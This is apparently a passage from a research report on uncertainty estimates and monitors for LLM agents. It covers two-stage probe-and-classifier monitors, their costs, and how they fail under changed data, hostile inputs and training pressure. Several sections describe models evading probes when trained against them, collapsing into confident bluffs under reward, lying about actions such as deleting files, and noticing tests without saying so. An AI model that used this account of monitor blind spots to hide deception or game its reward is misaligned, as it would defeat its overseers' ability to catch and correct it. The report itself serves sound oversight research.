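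Han and colleagues report that their probes need up to 100 times fewer operations than a sampling method that generates ten more passages with a 405-billion-parameter model and builds a graph of which claims appear in which passages. Compared with methods that use five samples, the reduction was a little over tenfold. Every method they tested, including the probe, also needs another model to split the passage into claims, so checking a long passage with a probe still takes a non-negligible amount of compute.

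Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, compare how many model calls different uncertainty methods need when a system retrieves five passages for each question and gives them to a language model. Their method uses a small model to predict how useful each passage will be, and takes the highest score as the confidence in the answer. By their count, this takes five calls to the small model, while semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 calls to the language model and 45 comparisons.

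The 11 calls include the original answer, which the system has to generate under either method. It is fairer to count ten extra calls and up to 45 comparisons between samples for sampling, against five small calls for the other method. Sampling takes less computation than even those counts suggest, because all ten samples can share one reading of the passages and the answers were at most 50 tokens long. The gradient-norm speedup was also calculated without the original answer.

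Their method also takes a lot of compute to train. For the larger question sets, the language model typically answered about 40,000 questions once for each of five passages, and a 72-billion-parameter model judged the 200,000 answers. If the method saves ten calls per question, it has to be used on about 20,000 new questions to save as many calls as it took to generate those answers. Even with fewer calls per question, its AUROC was at least as high as that of semantic entropy in all 18 combinations of model and question set.

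### Generating less of the answer

Estimating uncertainty before the answer is complete also saves computation. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) developed a score called Logit Magnitude. At each position, it adds up the largest logits, which are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The answer's score is the average of the highest totals, usually the top five or ten. The model stops writing when no new position has entered that top group for a while.

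Zhu and colleagues tested the score on short answers about conversations, news articles and patient records. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, stopping early shortened the average answer about conversations from 19.4 tokens to 16.3 and barely changed the AUROC (0.793 to 0.791). On news articles, stopping early saved 25% of the tokens. For patient records, the early score had an AUROC of 0.77 after 38 tokens, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy after 430. On news articles, semantic entropy was slightly better, at 0.76 compared with 0.75. The score failed on patient records with Llama 3, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated raw scores.

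Most of the saving therefore comes from generating one answer instead of ten. Stopping early adds little because the answers are short and the rule waits 10 to 20 tokens before it stops. It might save more on long answers, which the study didn't cover. But it helps only when the overseer will discard the answer or send the question elsewhere, because the user still needs the rest of a good answer.

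Zhu and colleagues also trained a predictor that estimates the score from the prompt alone, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the news articles. But the predictor reads the prompt with a separate encoder, which has 2 billion parameters by default and needs about $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations for a 1,000-token prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model that has already read the prompt needs only about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ operations to write a 20-token answer, so the predictor uses 25 times as much computation as generating the answer. The predictor makes more sense for much larger models or long answers. A probe on the last hidden state of the prompt would avoid the second reading.

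### Two-stage monitors

A two-stage monitor scores everything with a method that uses little compute, then applies a more compute-intensive check only to what the score flags. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 200 are bad. A probe flags about 1,000 runs, including 180 (90%) of the bad ones and 820 good ones. A larger model then reads the flagged runs and catches 144 (80%) of the 180 bad ones. Together, the two stages catch 72% of the 200 bad runs. Of the 56 missed, the probe missed 20 and the larger model missed 36.

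If the larger model costs ten cents per run and the probe costs almost nothing, the monitor costs $100. Having the larger model read every run would cost $1,000 and catch 160 bad runs, 16 more than the monitor catches.

The monitor also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the larger model wrongly flags 5% of the good runs it reads. If the probe filters the runs first, the larger model wrongly flags 41, and staff receive 185 runs, 78% of them bad. If the larger model reads every run, it wrongly flags 490, and staff receive 650 runs, 25% of them bad.

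The 72% figure assumes that the probe and the larger model make independent errors. If they tend to miss the same bad runs, the figure will rise or fall depending on how the overseer combines them. In the table, the larger model would catch 160 of the 200 bad runs if it read every run.

| Of the 20 bad runs that the probe misses, the larger model would | Caught if both must flag a run | Caught if either can flag a run |
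|---|---|---|
| miss all 20 | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
| miss 4, as with independent errors | 144 (72%) | 196 (98%) |
| catch all 20 | 140 (70%) | 200 (100%) |

Shared blind spots do less damage in a two-stage monitor, where both the probe and the larger model must flag a run, than when the overseer runs both checks on everything and investigates whatever either one flags. In the two-stage monitor, the larger model would have missed the bad runs that the probe clears anyway. Investigating whatever either check flags catches 98% of bad runs if the errors are independent, but only 90% if the blind spots fully overlap.

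When the probe and the larger model wrongly flag the same good runs, staff waste time reviewing them. If all 490 good runs that the larger model wrongly flags were among the 820 that the probe passes on, staff would receive 634 runs instead of 185.

The most serious problem is a kind of bad run that neither check can detect and that the overseer's test data didn't include. Suppose 50 of the 200 bad runs are of this kind. The monitor catches 72% of the other 150, or 108 runs, so its true detection rate is 54%, but the overseer still believes it is 72%.

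To discover this, the overseer has to review some runs that the monitor did not flag. In the original example, the probe cleared about 9,000 runs, 20 of them bad, so a reviewer would read about 450 runs for each bad one found. With the undetectable runs included, 65 would be bad, or about one in 140. A few hundred random reviews could reveal the problem, but a few dozen probably wouldn't.

### Two-stage monitors in use

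McKenzie and colleagues tested two-stage monitors for detecting high-stakes interactions, conversations in which the model's actions or outputs could have serious consequences. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and tool use. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as separate models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved the probes further.

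The probe was too weak to use alone. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. Single words could also cause errors. The probe classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency".

McKenzie and colleagues therefore sent some cases to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, doing this for 40% of cases worked as well as using the language model alone on all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two made different errors.

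The monitor sent the cases closest to the middle of the probe's ranking, rather than those with the highest scores. This suited the test data because half of it was high-stakes, so the probe was least sure about the cases in the middle. If only 2% of runs were bad, almost all the runs in the middle of the ranking would be good.

Kramár and colleagues used a rule that adapts more easily to rare problems. To detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, they set two thresholds. They accepted everything below the lower one, flagged everything above the upper one, and sent only the cases in between to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than Flash did as a classifier, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The bank could use the same rule, sending runs with very high scores straight to staff and runs in the middle band to a larger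 model.

A probe for stakes could complement a probe that estimates whether an output is wrong, since both can use the same hidden states.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a two-stage monitor that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It detects misuse rather than errors, but their results show how much each design change reduced computation. Their original monitor was a single classifier, a fine-tuned language model that read every exchange. They replaced it with a newer classifier and added a second, about a third the size of the newer one, to screen exchanges first. The small classifier passed about 10% of exchanges to the newer one. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but the newer classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, so screening contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

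The reason is that the small classifier was not very cheap. If screening costs a fraction $r$ of the full check and passes on a fraction $f$ of cases, the cost relative to checking everything is

$$r + f$$

With $r = 0.33$ and $f = 0.10$, the total is 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it.

Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe brought $r$ close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it affect users. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic to the newer classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about 1/8 of the computation of the version with the small classifier, and about 1/40 of that of the original single classifier. Much of the 40-fold saving came from the newer classifier, but the probe still reduces computation about 18-fold compared with running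 that classifier on everything.

When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the final score is a weighted average of their scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. This average worked better than either score alone on a set of recorded attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though the training data were similar. The probe therefore seems to have somewhat different blind spots because it reads hidden states instead of text.

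### Choosing the costly check

An overseer might run a correctness probe on every answer, resample only the answers it flags, and drop a flag when the samples agree. This could lose the probe's main advantage, its ability to detect errors that the model repeats consistently across samples. Suppose 80 of 200 errors are consistent and the probe flags 90% of both kinds, or 72 consistent errors and 108 others. If resampling detects 90% of those others and none of the consistent errors, the monitor catches only 97 of the 200 errors (49%), compared with 180 for the probe alone.

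After a probe, a model from a different family is a better compute-heavy check than resampling, since Tan and colleagues found that models seldom share consistent errors. Resampling is more useful after token probabilities or stated confidence, when the overseer has no labels to train a probe. If an overseer resamples after a probe, averaging the two scores is safer than letting the samples overrule the probe. With averaging, an answer with a very high probe score can stay flagged even when all the samples agree.

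## Robustness to attack, training pressure and deliberate falsehood

An uncertainty estimate that did well in tests can fail later for several reasons. At the bank, the data might change because the agent starts opening accounts for companies as well as individuals. An applicant might upload a document containing text meant to make the agent seem confident. The agent's developer might reward low uncertainty scores when training the next version. Or the agent might report that it checked someone's identity despite having information that it didn't. The table shows how each would affect the estimate in principle.

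| | Sample agreement | Token probabilities | Self-assessment | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed data | old threshold may not fit | old threshold may not fit | calibration may not hold | learned pattern may not hold |
| Hostile input | fails if every sample gives the same wrong answer | fail if the input makes a wrong answer likely | an instruction to sound certain can raise it | fails if the input alters the cue it relies on |
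| Training that rewards low uncertainty | samples converge, right or wrong | probability concentrates on one answer | stated confidence rises | hidden states can shift until errors look safe |
| Deliberate falsehood | high if the model repeats the lie | high if the lie is the likely output | can be part of the lie | can work if hidden states still reflect the truth |

### Changed data

Even if a score still ranks answers well on new data, its threshold may be wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested this for 19 methods in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of a model's errors, applied them to trivia questions, and measured the gap between that target and the share actually caught. The table gives the average gap for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points, for each set of questions used to choose the threshold.

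| Estimate | Trivia | Google searches | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Length-normalised probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| P(True), with other samples in the prompt | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

An overseer who set a P(True) threshold on mathematics to catch 80% of errors might catch only 55% on trivia. The threshold can also catch a larger share of errors than intended, in which case reviewers receive far more answers than they planned for.

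Probes can fail when only the length of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on harmful requests inserted into large amounts of code, among other inputs. These probes measure misuse, not uncertainty, but they work in the same way as correctness probes. The table shows the share of attacks that two of the probes missed, and the share that Flash missed when prompted to act as a classifier.

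| Attacks | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Inside a long input | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| New red-team prompts | 48% | 42% | 21% |

A 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up less than 0.06% of the linear probe's average, so it barely affects the result. The windowed probe avoids this by keeping the highest score from any run of ten tokens.

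Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a long input has more chances to produce a false alarm. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false high score, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The windowed probe flagged only 1.2%, so the problem is avoidable, but an overseer has to test for it on inputs of realistic length.

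### Hostile inputs

Bakman and colleagues also tried to distort the estimates by placing a short instruction before each question to answer confidently and without hesitation. This made several methods worse at detecting errors, and on GPT-4o-mini it particularly affected those based on token probabilities. Methods that compare samples were less affected, probably because the instruction changes how firmly the model writes without specifying an answer, so a model that doesn't know a date still gives different dates across samples. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most methods.

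Sampling loses this advantage when the hostile input supplies the answer. Samples vary only where the input allows more than one answer, so if a forged document contains a false company registration number, the agent will probably copy that number in all ten samples, and they will agree.

The Gemini results show that reading hidden states doesn't reliably protect against hostile prompts. The windowed probe did better than Flash on public jailbreaks, but it missed twice as many red-team prompts, in which another model had reworded harmful requests, than Flash did. Part of the reason is that Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting the threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught more. Even so, they conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

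### The argument for internal signals

The main argument for monitoring hidden states is that the model doesn't output them. Developers mostly train a model on what it writes, so training can teach it to write false or overconfident answers without directly pushing it to change the hidden states behind them. An attacker who works through prompts sees only the model's replies, and can't easily tell whether a prompt has lowered a probe's score. If the hidden states also contain information about whether the answer is true, a probe could detect errors that aren't apparent from the output.

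Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Honesty Is a Race*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model received a reward of $b$ whenever it claimed that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. It received $r$ for claiming that the conclusion didn't follow, but only if a checker confirmed its working. When the conclusion doesn't follow, a bluff that it does always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the model's success rate. With $p = 0.77$ and $b = r = 1$, an honest attempt earns 0.77 on average, compared with 1 for a bluff.

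Honesty usually collapsed when $pr/b$ was below 1. In collapsed runs, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow. On the simpler of two versions of the task, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the right verdict from the hidden states, so the model's output had changed far more than the information inside it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a much larger model. They trained one copy of a model to translate a hidden state into text and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations showed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

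Signals of this kind are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

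### Where the argument is weak

Every token in a prompt affects the model's hidden states, so an attacker can change them without seeing them. This weakens the premise that a prompt can't easily control hidden states. How easily an attacker can influence a probe depends on which cue it has learned. The probe for high-stakes conversations that changed its classification when researchers removed the word "emergency" would be easy to influence, even by accident. A probe that relies on the model's information about the answer should be harder to influence, but few studies establish which kind of cue their probes use.

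Training can violate the other premise, that hidden states stay the same, because it changes the weights that produce them. Even training that doesn't involve the probe can therefore make it out of date. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study in which reinforcement learning preserved the information a probe needs but rotated its direction. If the direction that separates right from wrong answers turns by an angle $\phi$, the separation along the old probe's direction shrinks to $\cos\phi$ of its former size. A 60-degree turn halves it, although a newly trained probe might work as well as the old one did.

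Using the probe's score in training is riskier. For the logistic probe described earlier, the estimated probability of an error, $\hat{p}$, changes with the hidden state $h$ according to

$$\frac{\partial \hat{p}}{\partial h} = \hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\,w$$

where $w$ is the probe's weights. A developer who adds $\hat{p}$ to the training loss as a penalty, and lets the gradient pass through the probe, therefore pushes the hidden state directly away from $w$. That lowers the score whether or not the answer improves. Researchers have found that models trained against a probe can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

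Bottman and Oblomkov's result is encouraging only for training in which the reward doesn't depend on the probe. Their reward encouraged the model to give a false output, but not to hide the truth from a probe. They also report the probe result for only one small model on one synthetic task, and they read the probe at a single token.

### Does sampling resist manipulation?

Training can make a model's samples agree on a false answer even without an attack, because they all come from the same weights and the same prompt. This weakens the parallel argument for sampling, that a false answer seems hard to hide because it must appear in nearly all of the separately generated samples to escape detection.

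The training method that Bottman and Oblomkov used, GRPO, shows how this happens. It generates $n$ answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the model gives the honest verdict with probability $h$, and the average rewards for honesty and bluffing are $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$, the expected push towards honesty from that prompt is proportional to

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(\mu_H - \mu_B)$$

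Here $h(1-h)$ is 0.25 when the model is evenly divided and about 0.01 when it gives one verdict 99% of the time. As long as one verdict earns a higher reward, training keeps pushing the model toward it until nearly all the samples give that verdict. If bluffing earns the higher reward, the samples agree on the bluff, and the model would seem to have become very certain to an overseer who measures disagreement.

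Some developers directly reward agreement among a model's samples because this lets them train on questions without known answers. The training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the samples that match it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* includes a proof that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right. For example, if a model dates a company's founding to 1989 in 60% of samples and to the correct year, 1998, in 40%, this training would eventually make it always answer 1989. Semantic entropy would fall from 0.67 to zero, and accuracy would fall from 40% to zero.

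In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on competition mathematics with a reward for agreement between its own samples. It came to agree with itself much faster than a model trained on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 training steps on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered "0" to both a problem about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning on the first problem reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it still gave "0" as its final answer. Every sample agreed, so the model received the maximum reward. An overseer could have noticed the problem by comparing answers across questions, but not by comparing samples of one question.

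Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers can help when the most common answer starts out right, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when this can replace checking against true answers. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes models that improve at first and then collapse as they learn to exploit their own votes. The size of the training set may matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites experiments in which training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to high rewards without the intended learning. An overseer shouldn't use agreement to judge a model that has been rewarded for it, because a high score may reflect only that training.

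### Deliberate falsehood

A model that knowingly repeats one lie shows the same high agreement across samples as a model that makes a consistent error. If an agent has deleted a file and intends to deny it, every sample may contain the denial. Sampling is more likely to detect lies that require the model to invent details. An agent that falsely claims to have phoned a customer might give a different time or account of the call in each sample, unless its earlier text already states those details.

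A well-rehearsed lie also gets high token probabilities, so it looks safe by that measure, and a model asked for its confidence may continue the lie. P(True) has the same weakness if the new prompt preserves whatever led the model to lie. If the model lied because of an instruction that the new prompt leaves out, it may judge the answer honestly.

A lie could be easier for a probe to detect than a consistent error. A model that makes a consistent error may have no information that contradicts its answer, whereas a lying model has the truth available. The hidden states of the bluffing model in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, for example, still indicated the right verdict. This doesn't establish that the model intended to deceive anyone, but a monitor can flag the answer without determining intent.

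The probe has to suit the kind of lie. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work on models trained to cheat on coding tasks. When refitted after the training, probes for that domain could still separate cheating code from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse. A correctness probe trained only on honest mistakes might therefore miss lies, so an overseer should include known lies in its test data.

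An overseer without access to hidden states can ask different questions instead of repeating the same one. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that follows a suspected lie with a fixed set of unrelated questions and looks for patterns in the replies. The researchers trained it on GPT-3.5 prompted to lie about factual questions, and it also worked on other models and on models fine-tuned to lie. The lies were prompted or trained in, and the models are now several generations old, so the method needs new tests before anyone relies on it.

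### Defences and their limits

Varied training data protects mainly against the changes in input that it covers, so new kinds of hostile input remain a problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes needed both a suitable design and diverse examples to work across different inputs. Yet the windowed probe, which was trained on data that included attacks spread over several turns, still missed 26% of such attacks.

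One defence against training pressure is to keep some probes out of training and use them afterwards to check whether the model has learned to evade the others. Another is to train new probes on the changed model. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested both on a 1-billion-parameter model that sometimes wrote toxic replies. For each of 10,000 prompts, a probe scored five replies, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply to the highest. They trained a second model in the same way, using a text classifier instead of the probe.

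| | Probe in training | Text classifier in training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies (23% before training) | 14% | 11% |
| AUROC of held-out probes | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| AUROC of newly trained probes | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Surprisingly, toxicity became harder to detect in the model that was never trained against a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score encourages the model to preserve the features the probe uses. Alternatively, the classifier may have removed the most obvious toxic replies and left borderline ones. Each result comes from a single training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 14% and 11% is three replies.

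Wehner and Fritz also tried passing the gradient through the probe while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. This lowered the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. The model evaded the probe slightly, with the probe's AUROC at 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 without the probe penalty. Newly trained probes scored 0.96 to 0.97.

Retraining can restore a probe whose direction has drifted, but it requires new labelled examples from the changed model. Labelled failures are hard to collect if failures are rare, and hardest if the model is hiding them. Retraining can't recover information that the hidden states no longer contain in a usable form. Probes held out of training need labelled failures too, and they may share a weakness with the probe used in training if they have the same design and read the same layer.

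The simplest defence is to keep the uncertainty score out of the reward, but the score can still enter training indirectly. A developer who discards every flagged answer and trains on the rest is rewarding low scores. Choosing the version of a model with the fewest flags has a similar, though weaker, effect.

If a developer does train on the score, blocking the gradient through the probe seems to help. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study in which a probe stayed largely reliable after its score was used in training, as long as no gradient passed through it. A developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, where they used probe scores as rewards to train a 12-billion-parameter model to retract or correct its false claims. The model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden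 states, because the probes read only the frozen copy's. It can still learn wording that produces a high score in the frozen copy.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims before any revision. The rest came from flagging claims as the model wrote and having it revise them, with the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts.

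The detector's accuracy also affects what the model learns. In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), training with lie detectors reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the model learned from responses collected beforehand instead of its own new attempts, and when a strong penalty kept it close to the original model. To see why the detection rate matters, suppose an undetected lie earns a reward of 1, a detected lie earns 0 and an honest answer earns 0.6. Lying earns more on average if the detector catches fewer than 40% of lies, so a weak detector would train the model to lie. A detector that initially catches 70% makes honesty the better choice, but only as long as the model doesn't find lies that the detector misses.

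## Scoring a finished agent run

The methods described so far mostly score a single answer. When the bank's agent finishes opening an account, a reviewer needs one score for the whole run, which may include dozens of messages, lookups and changes to records. A mistake in any of these can make the run fail, though the agent can also fix it later.

### Uncertainty over a whole trajectory

Oh and colleagues define trajectory uncertainty as the joint uncertainty over everything that happens in a run. At turn $i$ the agent takes an action $A_i$, such as a tool call or a message, and receives an observation $O_i$, such as a database record or a client's reply. $E_i$ is the state of the environment, including the conversation so far. If $U$ measures entropy, the total for a run of $T$ turns is

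$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\,\big]$$

where the first term covers the task and the user's opening request.

As with single answers, this uncertainty isn't the probability of failure. Suppose the agent asks a client for their date of birth. If every date in the past century is equally likely, the reply adds 10.5 nats, even though asking was right and the answer makes later mistakes less likely. A choice between equally good actions also adds uncertainty but no risk. Oh and colleagues want successful runs to have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

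The observation terms are also hard to estimate. An agent's model can assign a probability to a customer's reply, but the customer isn't a copy of that model. When Oh and colleagues used a second language model to play the customer, the two models assigned clearly different probabilities to the same messages.

Most methods therefore drop the observations and take the average, maximum or last value of the action terms. Oh and colleagues tested averages on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 agents. Token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more steeply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

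### Why good step scores don't give a good run score

Perfectly calibrated scores for each step don't determine how often the whole run succeeds. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time and is scored 0.95, and the run succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of the time. If the steps either all succeed or all fail, it succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are spread so evenly that every run contains two or three of them, no run succeeds.

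Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove the same point with two steps and one fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance and so does the run. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each still has a 50% chance but the run always fails. Multiplying the step scores gives 25% both times. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes,

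$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Multiplying the step scores gives the probability that every step succeeds if each score is the probability that its step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Ordinary step calibration doesn't provide these conditional probabilities.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to find a mug, wash it and put it away. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A built-in planner gave the distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that distance. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual rate of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622. By step 50 the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Multiplication underestimated the success rate, as expected when success at one step makes success at the next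 more likely.

In practice, overconfident step scores can distort the estimate for a whole run more than correlated errors between steps do. If an agent claims 95% confidence at each step but is right 80% of the time, the gap is 15 points for one step. Over four independent steps, the claimed chance that every step is right is 81%, but the actual chance is 41%. Lin and colleagues saw this with chains of four unrelated questions, where average calibration errors grew from 0.16 to 0.20 per question to between 0.36 and 0.53 per chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.468, while the correlation shifted it by only 0.048.

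Multiplying step scores also assumes that an agent can't recover from a failed step, though real agents often retry a failed call or reverse a mistake. Counting a step as correct whenever the run can still succeed would solve this in principle, but scoring a step would then require predicting the outcome of the whole run, which is the original problem.

### Asking for the run score directly

An overseer can avoid multiplication by asking the agent how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues asked for this forecast at every step, along with the agent's confidence in its current action. They compared both with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. The table shows AUROC for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

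| Agent and task | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counting steps works well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing runs continue towards the step limit. The product of step confidences may rank runs well for the same reason, since it shrinks with every step. Llama's forecasts are probably better than the AUROC of 0.29 suggests, because these AUROCs pool forecasts from all stages of a run, and the late ones come mostly from failing runs. Forecasts that drift upwards during a run will therefore score badly even if they separate successful runs from failing ones at any given step.

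The forecasts did drift upwards. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points below its success rate over the first ten steps and 42 points above it over the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on the HotpotQA questions, was overconfident by about 25 points early on and 61 points late, though the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. A single calibration figure for a whole run would partly hide this pattern in Qwen3.5-9B, whose early and late errors have opposite signs.

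Lin and colleagues excluded a run's final length from their main baseline because it isn't available during the run. It can be informative when reviewing finished runs, though. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, above that of the agent's own forecast. Any score for a finished run should therefore have to outperform the run's length as a predictor of success.

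### Three kinds of estimate on the same runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of methods for scoring finished runs. It tests five models on four datasets. The models are GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The datasets are the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with 200 tool-use tasks, and the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench, with 114, 50 and 114 tasks.

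Each model did each task once at a temperature of 0, and every method had to score this reference run. For methods that measure agreement, the model did the task three more times at 0.7. The benchmarks determined whether the reference run had succeeded. For retail and airline tasks, they did this mainly by comparing the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

The token-probability scores used only the tokens of each action, such as a tool call. The score for the whole run was the first, average, lowest or last of the turn scores. For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its final action and either gave P(True) or stated its confidence. Agreement could be measured on the closing message, the actions, or the outcome of the whole run.

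Action-set consistency compares which kinds of action the runs used. If $S$ is the set of action types in the reference run and $S_j$ the set in sample $j$, the score over $m$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|}$$

Suppose the bank's agent looks up a client, checks their identity and opens an account. One sample takes the same three actions, another skips the identity check, and a third takes all three and sends a confirmation. The overlaps are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average to a score of 0.81. The measure ignores order, repetition and the details of each call, so the first sample would still count as a perfect match if it had opened the account in the wrong name.

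Trajectory equivalence is the share of samples that reach the same outcome as the reference run, as judged by another language model from both transcripts. In this example, that model should reject the sample with the account in the wrong name and accept the other two, for a score of 0.67. It should accept even the sample that skipped the identity check, because it compares outcomes, not methods. Bouchard and Chauhan used Gemini Flash-Lite for this and checked its judgments against the final databases for 1,365 pairs of runs. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

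The study reports family averages of 0.628 for token probabilities, 0.691 for self-assessment, 0.705 for action consistency, 0.686 for trajectory equivalence and 0.603 for agreement between closing messages. But these figures use each family's best scorer for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, chosen after seeing the results, whereas an overseer has to choose a scorer in advance. The table compares the published figures with the averages for one fixed scorer from each family, calculated from the study's rounded results.

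| Family | Scorers to choose from | Best scorer each time | One fixed scorer | Same scorer, τ²-bench only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Action consistency | 4 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectory equivalence | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Number of turns | 1 | | | 0.66 |

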